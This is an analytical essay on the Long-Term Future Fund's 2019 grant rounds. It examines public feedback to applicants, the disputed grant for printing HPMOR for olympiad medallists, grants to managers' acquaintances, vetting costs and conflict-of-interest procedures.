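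Ladish returned to the thread after a couple of months of research. He thought that several collapse scenarios were plausible in the next hundred years, but that recovery would probably take between a few decades and a couple of centuries. He also thought that states could do far more than individuals to prepare, and he did not have the skills for a project on that scale, so he moved on to other risks. The next person with the same idea could read his conclusions and Habryka's questions before applying.

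The EA Hotel, in the English seaside town of Blackpool, housed people working on effective altruism projects for little or no money. Habryka liked the idea of a cheap safety net that would let people take risks. But he thought the hotel had been too eager for publicity, which could attract people who only wanted free accommodation. He also worried that its young, dedicated residents might be easy to manipulate, or might form a frustrated group at odds with the rest of the movement. Finally, he doubted that Greg Colbourn, who ran the hotel, wanted to manage it in the long run.

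Colbourn replied that he had never sought publicity. *The Economist* had contacted the hotel while he was on holiday, and published an article even though he had asked for more time. A journalist from *The Times* had booked a phone call and then turned up at the door with a photographer. The hotel had since refused about 20 media requests. Habryka added a note to his feedback saying that this objection was now mostly false, though he still thought something had gone wrong.

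Habryka did not withdraw his other two objections. Colbourn agreed that he did not want to run the hotel permanently and asked for help finding a manager. He also replied that the residents' average age was about 28 and that most of them kept up with the wider movement. A former guest supported him, but nobody could yet know how the hotel's culture would develop. The publicity objection was easier to settle because it concerned past events that Colbourn knew about and Habryka did not. Funders make many mistakes of this kind, and an applicant who sees the criticism can often correct them in a few minutes.

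Habryka already favoured paying the hotel's costs for the next year and thought he would probably recommend a grant in the next round. Knowing that they came close may help applicants as much as knowing what went wrong.

Habryka could not keep up with all the requests for feedback. One applicant had asked for $12,375 to build a database of people working on existential risk. Habryka promised feedback within days, later apologised for the delay, and then planned to reply around the time of the next round, but no reply appeared in the thread. Another reader pointed the applicant to an existing database that seemed relevant, which was useful feedback that the applicant got only by describing the project in public.

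### One reader's audit

Another reader used the April report to check whether the fund was finding projects that individual donors and large foundations would otherwise miss, which this reader saw as the fund's purpose. The reader counted the grants that nobody else would have found or funded, and called them "counterfactually unique".

| Grants counted as unique | Number, out of 23 | Amount | Share of $923,150 |
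|---|---|---|---|
| All except MIRI, CFAR and Ought | 20 | $673,150 | 73% |
| Also leaving out four disputed grants | 16 | $535,150 | 58% |

By the same standard, Beckstead's last round, which funded four established recipients, would have scored zero. The reader considered the April round an extremely significant improvement.

The audit assumes that other funders would have missed anyone who was not an established organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups contradict this in at least two cases. Lucius Caviola received $50,000 for research at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism, and the EA Meta Fund was sharing the cost. Jacob L., who received $27,000 for a forecasting platform, already had support from other funders and had applied only because of logistical problems with them. Without these two, the first count falls to 18 grants and $596,150, or 65% of the money, and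 the stricter count to 14 grants and $458,150, just under half.

The AI Safety Camp's $25,000 grant is also doubtful, because CEA had considered it too. Without these three grants, the fund would still have scored far higher than in 2018.

The audit also does not measure whether the grants were good. Other funders may have seen a project and rejected it for sound reasons. The EA Meta Fund had declined to support Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, before the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $50,000. The earlier refusal makes it clearer that the grant was unique, but is hardly evidence that it was a good one.

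For the stricter count, the reader left out grants that more than one commenter had criticised and that remained in dispute. These were $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning; $70,000 for Metaculus; and $40,000 for two individuals without a specific project. Habryka had written up all four. This may be a coincidence, since he wrote 15 of the 23 write-ups and it would happen about 15% of the time by chance. But commenters can more easily find fault with a long explanation than with forty words of praise, so a count based on their complaints may be biased against the grants that the managers explained best.

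Even so, anyone could correct the audit from the same write-ups the reader had used. With only a list of names and amounts, nobody could have done the audit or corrected it.

### Whether donors trusted the fund more

Habryka thought that if people gave more because they had come to trust the fund's decisions, their donations would encourage more openness. The fund also had good uses for more money. When a reader asked how short of funds it was, Habryka estimated that the next grants on its list would be at most 20% less valuable than the weakest ones it was making.

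Several readers said they trusted the fund more. One disagreed with some of the decisions but thought significantly more favourably of the fund as a whole because of the detail. Another criticised one of the grants but was significantly more confident that the fund would find small projects that individual donors could not easily reach. A third found the report more transparent and informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. These comments are better evidence than unqualified praise, because two of the three readers trusted the managers more without agreeing with all their choices.

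Openness could also put people off. The reader who asked for stronger evidence thought that a newcomer who saw the HPMOR grant and its rationale would be "utterly disenchanted" with the whole movement. Such newcomers would probably leave without commenting, so the thread is likely to make the response look better than it was. Even the admirers did not report giving more money.

The amounts the fund gave away do not settle the question. The unexpected $715,000 donation arrived before the managers had published any long write-ups, so it cannot have been a response to them. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, puts the 2020 grants at about $1.3 million, a quarter less than in 2019. But without the $715,000, the 2019 total would have been about $1.04 million, and the 2020 total would have been about a quarter higher.

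From March 2022 to March 2023 the fund granted about $9.1 million, seven times as much as in 2020. By then it had different managers, received four times as many applications and accepted 30% of them instead of 16%. Its reports had also become shorter, so the growth is weak evidence that the long write-ups of 2019 helped. The amount granted also depends on the quality of the applications and the managers' time as well as on donations.

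## The dispute over giving a Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics medallists

Of the April recommendations, readers argued most about the $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to young mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the book and published it free online. In it, Harry Potter's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry runs experiments to find out how magic works.

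Yagudin applied for the grant on behalf of EA Russia, a group of effective altruists. He wanted printed sets of the fan fiction for the medallists of two contests for school pupils, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv in 2019 and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Saint Petersburg in 2020. Habryka later clarified in the Long-Term Future Fund's post that the organisers would give the sets as prizes to everyone who qualified to take part, about 650 people.

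### Habryka's argument

Habryka divided the case into three questions: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are a good audience for it, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

He answered the question about readers partly from experience, saying that a substantial number of the top people in the community had joined because of HPMOR. These people, who included some of that round's grantees and some of the fund's managers, said the book had shaped how they worked on the long-term future.

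Habryka also thought the book trained people to treat the world as something they could understand, which he considered rare and important. Readers follow characters' thoughts as they form a hypothesis, make a prediction and give up the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The characters need real findings about genetics, probability and the biases of human judgment to decide what to do. Yudkowsky also made the mysteries solvable before the end, and many readers had solved them with the methods the book teaches. Hundreds of thousands of people had read the book, mostly for pleasure.

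The evidence from experience starts with people the book influenced, so it doesn't show what share of readers it influences. Suppose that 300,000 people have read it and 300 of them, or one in 1,000, went on to serious work on the long-term future. At that rate, 650 sets would produce less than one such person on average, at about $43,000 per person. If olympiad contestants respond ten times as often, the same sets would produce six or seven, at about $4,300 each. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the cost per person depends on who gets the book.

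Habryka thought the contestants were a very promising group. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and most contestants have not yet chosen a university. He had met similar teenagers at SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted students, and had found them altruistic and ambitious. Since many contestants would be minors, he wanted the project to respect their autonomy and put no social pressure on them. He relied on the olympiads' organisers, who had long experience of protecting young people, to ensure this.

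He was much less sure about the team. He did not know Yagudin, had little information about the people involved and had received no strong endorsement of them, and he called this "the weakest link in the argument". But he was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar students, and with the team behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. He also thought little could go wrong.

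One of these reassurances may have been false. Mikhail Samin, who organised the Russian printing, denied in 2025 that anyone had coordinated with his team. In a forum discussion archived as *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, he wrote that he had been surprised to learn of the grant in 2019. This is one person's account, given six years later, but he was in a position to know. If he is right, Habryka had only half the support he thought he had for the step he already considered weakest, and he would have learned this by sending Samin one message.

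### Cheaper books and a free talk

The commenter who had demanded stronger evidence, whom others addressed as Morgan, assumed that the grant was meant to bring medallists into effective altruism and to teach them to reason. For the first aim, Morgan thought more relevant books were available at a lower price, such as Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, and a link to Singer's TED talk would cost nothing. In Morgan's view, Habryka therefore had to show that HPMOR worked enough better than these to justify the extra cost. Igor Terzic, another commenter, agreed that material more directly about effective altruism or AI would be a much more cost-effective way to engage olympiad contestants.

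Yagudin replied that the organisers he had contacted had read HPMOR, which he thought had helped a good deal in persuading them to give out anything at all. He said they would not have accepted the other books as prizes. This answers the comparison with Singer's book well, because a cheaper book is no use if nobody will hand it out. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with the talk, since anyone can send a link, though an unsolicited link is easy to ignore.

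Habryka and another commenter rejected the aim that Morgan had attributed to them. The commenter thought nobody should try to persuade IMO contestants to join the movement. The commenter wanted them to think clearly, independently and about the long term, and thought it would also be a good result if they then decided that effective altruism had major flaws. Habryka agreed, and said that trying to recruit young high-school students would be "actively bad" from the point of view of integrity. He thought the olympiad organisers liked HPMOR for its own sake, whereas contestants would probably see the other books as an attempt to draw them into a group.

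This reply deserves a lot of weight. Teenagers at a mathematics contest have not asked for advice about which movement to join, and a prize from the organisers carries some of their authority. A book that argues openly for a cause may be the more honest gift in one respect, because readers can see what they are being asked to do. But Habryka was right that the cheaper alternatives served a different aim, which he did not want to pursue.

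The plan did not fully fit this principle. The application proposed adding a leaflet from CFAR about effective altruism and rationality. Yagudin told Morgan that he shared the concern that HPMOR was "not EA enough", and hoped that the leaflet, together with SPARC and its European counterpart ESPR, would help. Habryka said the leaflet was a pamphlet for the two summer programmes and did not mention effective altruism. If the leaflet had matched the application's description, the prize would have included some of the advocacy he objected to.

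Habryka still saw some value in showing contestants that a community concerned with the long-term future existed. His evidence that the book worked was largely that people had read it and joined that community. If joining matters little, he needed other evidence that the book improves readers' thinking, and he offered only his theory of what it teaches and his experience of similar teaching at SPARC.

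### What medallists still have to learn

Morgan also doubted the second aim. Students who had just done well at a mathematics olympiad were, in Morgan's view, the group most likely to have strong reasoning skills already and to understand Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence).

Ben Pace replied that there are many levels of skill above that of a typical olympiad contestant. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who advised politicians and the founders of AI companies because he could think clearly about important questions. Pace had known many students at Oxford who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. He considered the grant one of the safest bets on the list. Pace had helped write Habryka's April write-ups, so he was not an independent judge.

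Habryka agreed with Pace, and added that most intellectual progress comes from a very small number of people, so slightly improving their judgment could be worth a great deal. Another commenter cited *Invisible Geniuses*, a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best American mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

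Morgan's objection is weak as a general claim about medallists, because solving contest problems and judging uncertain claims about the world are different skills. But Pace and the commenter mostly showed that the contestants were talented and had something left to learn, and neither showed that a novel would teach it. The Fields Medal figure also describes gold medallists, a small minority of the 650.

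A reader asked why the fund had chosen mathematics over science or engineering. Habryka thought the mathematics olympiads were the largest, attracted the best people and tested skills that might help with AI alignment. SPARC and ESPR could also take in contestants inspired by the book, and he thought other competitions had less support of this kind. The same group had asked about giving books at other competitions, but Habryka wanted to see first how this grant turned out.

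### The price of a set

The $28,000 for 650 sets comes to $43 per set. A commenter thought this was high. Yagudin replied that it was an upper limit, because he had not known the cost of printing on demand when he applied. He now expected an EGMO set to cost between $34 and $40, and an IMO set to cost less because he would be ordering more. Each set had four hardcover volumes and about 2,000 pages. If all 650 sets cost $34 to $40 each, the project would cost between $22,100 and $26,000.

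Several readers agreed that the idea was worth trying but doubted that contestants should get the whole book. One estimated that a set would weigh two kilograms and thought it would be a nuisance to receive. Others feared that its length would put people off, and suggested giving out the short booklet of opening chapters that CFAR used at its workshops. Another proposal was to split the story into six volumes, give out the first two or three and offer to post the rest to anyone who wrote in, which would also start some useful conversations. A harsher critic thought that if the fund wanted to use the book as propaganda, it should at least pay an editor first.

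Habryka estimated that a full set cost about $30 more than a booklet. He thought the set made a significantly better impression, and that a good first impression on a top IMO contestant was easily worth more than $50. He believed that having to get the rest of the story separately would put off more readers than the size of the set would. He had lent his printed copy to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the book if given only a link or the opening chapters.

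On his figures, about $19,500 of the $28,000 would pay for giving contestants the whole book instead of just the start. That is a lot to spend on the evidence of five loans to acquaintances, and Habryka conceded that the choice was fairly close. Yagudin could also have easily tested the two options by giving booklets to half of the contestants and full sets to the other half, and later asking how far they had read. He had no time to experiment before EGMO but promised to consider the suggestions for the IMO.

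### Promises to organisers and advice to newcomers

The application mentioned "oral agreements" with the olympiads, and Morgan found it deeply unsettling that EA Russia had apparently promised books before it had the money. If EA Russia already had the money, the grant would free $28,000 for another purpose, and donors should know what that purpose was.

Yagudin said he had expressed himself badly. He had asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor, but had promised nothing. Habryka added that without the grant there would probably be no books, so the fund was not replacing anyone else's money. These replies answered the objection, which came from an ambiguous phrase in the application.

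Yagudin also said, however, that he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist, because he was aware of the reputational risks. The organisers knew the book, so he was not hiding what they would be giving out. But people responsible for several hundred teenagers might also want to know which movement is behind a gift, especially if it comes with a leaflet.

Morgan's last objection was to how the movement advertised the fund. The movement's introductory material presented EA Funds as the standard recommendation for effective donations, and newcomers who followed this advice would not expect to pay for fan fiction. Morgan did not blame the grant for this, but thought the funds could not both make risky bets and be the default choice for beginners. Morgan thought clearer warnings would help, as would recommending something else to newcomers.

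Habryka pointed to the warning on the fund's page about early-stage projects without track records. He admitted that donors would not necessarily learn from it to expect risky grants, and offered to propose better wording to his colleagues. He said he would keep arguing for early-stage and "potentially weird looking" grants, and thought donors should know this. Morgan was right on this point, and clearer wording would have taken the fund very little effort.

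### Reputation and the case for a private grant

Terzic instead thought the grant carried a potentially significant risk to the fund's reputation, and that the EA Meta Fund would be better suited to fund it. Habryka did not see the risk, because the olympiad organisers had read the book and were keen to give it out.

Another commenter, who called their own concerns minor, said that some people think HPMOR has little artistic merit and that others dislike fan fiction or the subcultures it comes from. Contestants who reacted this way might form a needlessly bad opinion of effective altruism. The commenter thought the overall effect depended on how many contestants would like the book, dislike it or not care.

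Habryka replied that the contestants would have little reason to connect the gift with effective altruism, and that many of them already knew the book. He accepted that some might come to dislike HPMOR or CFAR, but thought CFAR gained much more from a few enthusiasts than it lost from people who mildly disliked it. He still vaguely felt that there might be stranger consequences, and asked others to share their concerns.

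Both of his points also imply that the grant has a smaller benefit. If contestants do not know who is behind the gift, the movement gets less of the good first impression that he valued at more than $50. If many of them already know the book, some of the sets will go to people who have read it or decided not to read it.

Another commenter in the thread thought that giving away the books was harmless, but that posting information about a grant like this could be very bad publicity. On this view, Habryka's critics and supporters were considering the wrong audience when they discussed how the book might strike contestants. Asked for a reason, the commenter wrote only "I've seen it happen", then added that such a grant should "either not be made, or made in private", however well people behaved on the forum.

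The commenter gave no example, but the mechanism is plausible. A hostile reader can quote the one line with the amount and the words "Harry Potter" and leave out the three-step argument below it, so a longer explanation does little to protect a grant from such a reader.

If the fund does not make the grant, it loses whatever good the books would have done, but if it makes the grant in secret, it spends donors' money on something it expects some of them to dislike and takes away their chance to object or give elsewhere. A secret grant would also look far worse if somebody found out. Private donors don't owe strangers an explanation of how they spend their own money, so the argument for secrecy is much better advice for wealthy individuals than for a fund that collects money from the public. Morgan, who also worried about how the grant would look, wanted donors to know more about risky grants.

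An anonymous commenter soon wrote the kind of summary that worried people, listing "$28,000 to print hardback copies of fanfiction" among several grants and ending with "Wow". Another reader found the comment rude but partly useful, because people making a grant that looks absurd from outside should be especially sure of their reasons. This reader still thought there was very strong evidence that HPMOR brought people into the community. Habryka answered that weirdness is a poor predictor of how much good a project will do. He believed that it was nevertheless the best predictor of whether the major funders in effective altruism would support a project, and that this did great damage.

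The same reader suggested why people seldom state the reputational objection plainly. Many of the movement's institutions were trying to gain influence by earning respect in academia, and a strange grant could hurt them all even if it did good. But announcing a strategy of appearing respectable makes it less effective, so people call a project doubtful when they mean that it is embarrassing. If this is true, applicants with unusual projects will often hear reasons other than the real ones, a practice Habryka had set out to end.

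### Who paid, and whether anyone got the books

CEA did not pay for this grant or for the $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout in the community. Some commenters thought a different funder should handle Lee's grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's page lists both grants as recommendations that CEA did not approve, but the two cases were different.

CEA turned down Lee's grant because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined that too, judging it outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then provided the funding. CEA never reached a decision on Yagudin's grant because a private donor decided to fund the project first. The page does not name either donor.

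No source links either outcome to the criticism. The objections were public while CEA was still checking the grants, so they could have influenced it, and CEA's point about scope resembles what some commenters had written about Lee. But CEA had to check every grant for scope and legality, whether or not anyone complained, and it did not refuse the HPMOR grant. The books were eventually funded privately, as the anonymous advocate of secrecy had wanted, but only after the fund had published everything.

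There is also no public confirmation that contestants received the books. The fund's page has no information about delivery. Samin assumed in 2025 that some people had received them, but he had no part in the project. He also thought that the 2020 olympiad had been cancelled and that Yagudin should have returned most of the money. The IMO did take place that September, but remotely, so its organisers could not hand contestants a two-kilogram prize in person in Saint Petersburg.

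### The grant in later criticism

Critics continued to cite the grant, often as if the fund had paid it rather than recommended it. Hostile readers outside the movement cited it from the April report as a sign that effective altruists favoured their own culture. The mistake about payment is easy to make from the forum version of the report. Habryka had promised to update that version once he knew which grants CEA could make, but it still lists Yagudin as a recipient and gives $923,150 as the "total distributed". The original warning is still at the top, but readers have to go to the fund's website to learn what happened next.

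The case came up again in January 2025, when Samin (2025) asked for help in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*. He had contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had won olympiads and received HPMOR, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics, but nobody had time to use the details. A commenter asked whether this was the result of the $28,000 grant and accused Samin of taking the money, giving away fan fiction that anyone could read free online and never following up.

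Samin replied that he had nothing to do with the grant and that no money from effective altruism had gone into printing his books. According to *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, crowdfunding paid for 21,000 copies, 11,000 of them for contributors. Another reader said this was the second time in two months that the critic had attacked a group after confusing it with another.

Although the accusation was wrong, Samin's project is the closest thing to a trial of Yagudin's idea, with more than twice as many recipients. One important difference is that Samin sent books only to winners who asked for them, and they were presumably keener than the average contestant.

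He could report few results. The only follow-up had been an email to some of the younger winners about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. He believed that nearly everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had come to it through HPMOR, but this, like Habryka's evidence from 2019, leaves out the readers who did something else. Two IMO medallists in the discussion disagreed about the idea. One had entered AI safety partly because of the book and thought Samin's plan extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were a useful audience at all.

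## The dispute over grants to individuals and acquaintances

Habryka did not know Yagudin, and he considered this the weakest part of the case for the HPMOR grant. Critics of other April grants complained instead that the managers knew the recipients too well.

The complaint began when Habryka volunteered, in the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, that he had passed over some good plans because he could not judge the applicant without a lot of extra work. He added that this was probably why successful applicants tended to be people the managers had already dealt with. A reader found this understandable but "very unfortunate", and wanted a fund where living near a manager, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant.

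Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he had written up. He gave considerable weight to recommendations from people he trusted and to good judgment shown in public, for instance on the EA Forum or LessWrong. One applicant had a reference from the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka's only contact with Cowen had been an email exchange around 2015, but the reference helped because he thought well of Cowen's writing and grantmaking. It would have helped more if Habryka had known how freely Cowen gave references.

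An applicant therefore did not need to know a manager, but it was hard to succeed without a public record or a recommendation from someone the managers trusted. Few people seem to have received grants on their public record alone. After the August round, a reader noticed that, apart from Turner and Manheim, most of the independent AI safety researchers funded that year had little or no online presence. The reader named five people who seemed to deserve grants based on their LessWrong posts. Habryka answered that the fund received few applications from people like them, and that some of the recipients had come through Zhu's networking.

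One of the five then joined the discussion. They had made a single low-effort application, and had no referees because they knew few people in the research community. They suspected that people who work out their ideas online are often isolated, since others can get feedback from colleagues. If so, some of the researchers who most needed an open fund were also the least able to supply a reference.

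### Housemates and former colleagues

The closest tie in the April report was between Habryka and Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. Flexman received $20,000 for independent research. Habryka disclosed the tie in the write-up and said he was recommending the grant with more hesitation than most. He was its main supporter on the committee, and he had not personally seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" that clearly showed Flexman's judgment and competence.

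John Salvatier, who was looking for ways to pass skills between experts in different fields, had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka was excited by Salvatier's work and gave weight to his strong recommendation. But Habryka preferred to pay Flexman directly, so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration did not suit him. This meant that donors were backing a person without a fixed project. One critic called the plan very vague and wanted the fund to define the grant much more concretely before making it.

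Another reader asked what Flexman had done before. Habryka replied that Flexman had managed a small hedge fund, run a research project for the Democracy Defense Fund, done some research at Brown University and scored well in forecasting tournaments. The reply gave better evidence than anything in the write-up, including forecasting scores that outsiders can at least try to check, and Habryka published it only because the reader asked.

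Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers, nearly a tenth of the round in total. All three were doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to clear up the basic concepts of AI safety before anyone builds on them:

- **Nikhil Kunapuli** looked to biology. Most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down its ecosystem, and he hoped that the reasons would help explain how an AI system could try new things safely.
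- **Anand Srinivasan** wanted to prove what a particular AI system could and could not represent internally, given its design and training. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only "think" about positions and possible moves, so it cannot be plotting a takeover. With more powerful systems, researchers would have to rely on intuition to make this judgment, and he wanted to give them something more rigorous.
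- **David Girardo** was studying the basic elements from which a mind could build abstract ideas, using several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave almost the same two reasons for each grant. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the person. MIRI researchers would assess the results, and one of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had also recommended Girardo.

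Srinivasan had founded a software company with Zhu and managed six engineers there for two years. Zhu mentioned this as part of Srinivasan's background, without calling it a conflict of interest. Working with someone for two years is much better evidence of ability than an interview, but it is also an obvious reason for partiality. Readers could not tell how far Zhu's judgment reflected Srinivasan's ability and how far it reflected partiality, because the write-up included no opinion from anyone who knew Srinivasan's work but had not been in business with Zhu.

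Habryka had a tie to CFAR. He edited his write-up to add that CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked, which technically made him a CFAR employee. He stressed that LessWrong raised its own money and hired its own staff, and said he felt free to criticise CFAR. He admitted to being a tiny bit more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there, because he worked a floor away from them. His long list of doubts about CFAR supports his claim to independence, although he still recommended giving it more than any other applicant.

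### Lauren Lee and time to find new work

The sharpest objection concerned Lauren Lee, whom Habryka did not know well. She had taught at CFAR for about two years and asked for $20,000 to test new projects, including coaching for people and organisations working on existential risk. Habryka wrote that he could not evaluate her work on rationality himself, but several people he trusted had praised it.

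One commenter, who had no objection to the HPMOR grant, was more sceptical of this one. They thought it reasonable to take a chance on promising newcomers, as Zhu had done, but expected significantly more concrete evidence from someone who had already worked in the field for two years. The application listed few outputs that seemed likely to have a large impact. Some resembled CFAR's own activities, so the commenter asked why a former employee was better placed to provide them than CFAR. The commenter was especially concerned because they believed organisations had a history of holding members of the San Francisco Bay Area community to a lower standard and paying them what were essentially sinecures.

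Nobody replied to this comment, but the write-ups contain most of an answer. Habryka argued that low salaries in the field left people with little money to fall back on when they left a job. He would have preferred higher salaries but did not think they would come easily. He also thought Lee should aim for work that people in the community would pay for directly, and he was unlikely to recommend another six months without an exciting new project.

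In his write-up on McCaslin, who was also between jobs, he defended favouring insiders more frankly. He cited the startup investor Y Combinator's advice to companies that it is easier to move someone who has already shown skill and earned trust than to find someone completely new. He argued that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust.

This is good advice for filling one position, but it works less well as a fund's general policy. If each round gives known people more time to prove themselves, unknown people fall further behind, and the next group of managers will have even better reasons to prefer the people they know.

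Another reader accepted that people between jobs needed support but suggested the EA Hotel as a cheaper way to provide it. The hotel cost about $7,500 per person per year, so $20,000 would have paid for more than two and a half years there. The reader also pointed out that many people in the movement held savings in case they lost their income, and that most would never need them. A shared fund could hold less in total, and people could donate the rest.

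When someone objected that this would attract free riders, the reader proposed an insurance scheme. Members would pay a monthly premium, and anyone who lost a job could live at the hotel for up to a year. Since many members might lose their jobs at the same time, the scheme would itself need insurance. Nobody mentioned the advantage that members would qualify by paying, regardless of whom they knew. Lee's grant was one of the two that CEA did not pay.

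### How long it takes to judge a stranger

The managers had nearly 100 applications and about a month to review them. Habryka estimated that assessing an unknown applicant with a difficult plan took at least five extra hours, and often ten, because a manager had to contact and interview them, collect references and study the case. He expected the average grant to do more harm than good if the managers skipped this work.

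He estimated the additional work at 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 hours the committee had already spent on the round. That is five to ten hours for each of 50 applicants, roughly the number he thought would remain after the managers had dropped the weakest. The total of 330 to 580 hours is a month of full-time work for two to three and a half people.

A critic thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million, especially if the aim was to find the most effective ways to influence the long-term future. The critic also thought the job should require having time to assess strangers. If CEA could not find qualified people, the critic suggested, perhaps the movement paid too little for the work or did not value it enough, and perhaps EA Funds should not be distributing so much money.

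Habryka agreed that the movement badly needed more people who could assess grants. But he thought the fund would make much worse decisions if it required this much time, because nearly everyone with a record of good judgment already had another full-time job. He also argued that giving the fund less money would not help, because most other funders in the movement had even fewer staff for each dollar they gave away. He offered rough figures for three of them, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on these risks.

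The table converts his figures into dollars granted per hour of assessment, assuming that one person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Funder | Hours of assessment | Amount granted | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 15 to 20 people | 30,000 to 40,000 a year | at least $100 million a year | at least $2,500 to $3,300 |
| BERI, 2 people | 4,000 a year | $5 million a year | $1,250 |
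| GiveWell, 10 people | 20,000 a year | $20 million a year | $1,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April round | 80 | $923,150 | $11,500 |
| The same round with the extra vetting | 330 to 580 | $923,150 | $1,600 to $2,800 |

The figures support the critic's argument. The fund granted at least three times as much per hour as any of the others, and the extra vetting would have brought it into their range. The comparison is rough, since the 80 hours may not include all the managers' work, and the managers had also learned a lot about applicants through their ordinary jobs. But that knowledge was mostly about people they already worked with, so it does not help applicants they didn't know.

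### Blind review, outside reviewers and a paid secretariat

The same critic suggested that if the managers really had no time to assess applicants, they should judge proposals on their quality alone, without knowing who had written them. Or they could assess applicants more systematically, using past achievements and answers to standard questions, with the names more or less hidden.

Blind review would prevent managers from favouring a friend, but it would also hide much of the evidence for grants like these. Flexman's application, for example, would have been almost empty with the identifying details removed. Managers could have used blind review first, to choose which strangers deserved five or ten hours of their time, and then looked at names. Nobody in the thread proposed this, although it would have met part of Habryka's objection.

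Baum's offer of peer review addressed a different weakness, the managers' lack of expertise in some subjects. A specialist could judge an unknown applicant's work without a reference from a mutual friend. But in a small field, specialists may also be friends with applicants, and may know them better than the managers do.

Habryka liked the idea of several independent groups considering the same applications, because a single group was likely to miss good opportunities. A reader asked whether a committee could get the same benefit by splitting in half, judging separately and then comparing results. Habryka thought this would be an improvement for committees of six or more people, but the fund's had only five. He thought each group needed at least three members, because a smaller one might overlook the ways a grant could do harm.

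Another reader proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff, including a permanent secretariat to run the application rounds, answer routine questions, ask applicants for missing information, remove clearly unsuitable applications and perhaps send short private feedback. The fund paid out $1.76 million over the three rounds of 2019, so 5% would have been about $88,000, enough for one salary at the $60,000 that Habryka assumed for CEA staff.

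He thought it might make sense to hire someone part-time for interviews and background research, but was unsure who would manage this person and whether the benefit would justify the salary. At about $85 an hour, a rate one reader derived from Habryka's estimates of staff costs, 250 to 500 hours of vetting would cost $21,000 to $43,000, less than 5% of the April round. An assistant could have collected references and arranged interviews, which require little judgment, and left the decisions to the managers.

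### What a small grant costs

The $10,000 minimum also made it harder for unknown people to get started. A reader thought it strange that $10,000 was easier to get than $1,000, and expected applicants to ask for more than they needed.

Habryka's estimate of about $2,000 in overhead per grant, which he used to justify the minimum, came from a short calculation. He guessed that the work took up one full-time employee and half of another. Each could have earned $150,000 elsewhere, and CEA paid each about $60,000, of which about 30% went in tax. He counted the forgone earnings and the tax as the movement's loss:

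($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year

This averages $2,000 to $3,000 per grant across slightly fewer than 100 grants. He guessed that one more grant would add about half that cost, or between $1,000 and $2,000.

He had corrected this calculation after a reader found that the original total was $10,000 too high and that only one of the two amounts had been multiplied by 1.5. The reader also questioned why he counted the whole $150,000, since most people would not have donated all their earnings. If they gave away 10%, the yearly cost would be ($15,000 + $60,000) × 1.5 = $112,500, or about $1,100 per grant.

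Habryka thought the answer depended on whether one counted all the money held by people in the movement or only the money its institutions controlled. He preferred the first method but lowered his estimate. The reader doubted that a dollar held by a sympathetic person did as much good as a dollar held by a charity. That doubt seems right, since the fund existed to direct money more carefully than its donors could by themselves.

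None of these estimates justifies a fixed minimum of $10,000. One commenter worried that if the managers dropped the minimum and weighed the overhead case by case, unknown applicants would again be at a disadvantage, because their grants were harder to assess. The critic of the minimum replied that the managers could assume the same $2,000 overhead for every grant.

Small grants could also have helped the managers get to know strangers. Habryka was least confident about the $10,000 he recommended for Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study AI safety before starting a doctorate. He accepted less checking than usual partly because it was the smallest grant of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. The fund had also paid for an event Lummis organised the year before, and Habryka was happy with how it went. A $3,000 trial grant would give an unknown applicant a similar chance to build a record,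 and even with $2,000 of overhead it would cost half the minimum grant.

### What the managers did about conflicts of interest

One commenter suggested turning complaints about particular people into general rules, for example that managers should withdraw from decisions about their friends. The managers already had a looser, informal version of this rule. When a reader asked about it after the August round, Habryka described how it worked:

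1. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, left a note beside the application in the voting spreadsheet.
2. The others read the note and decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with the manager's own assessment.
3. Any manager could veto any grant. Habryka was confident that if one manager thought another had a strong conflict, the grant would go ahead only with independent evidence in its favour.
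4. If the conflicted manager's vote had affected the result, the write-up disclosed the tie, and sometimes a second manager added an assessment.

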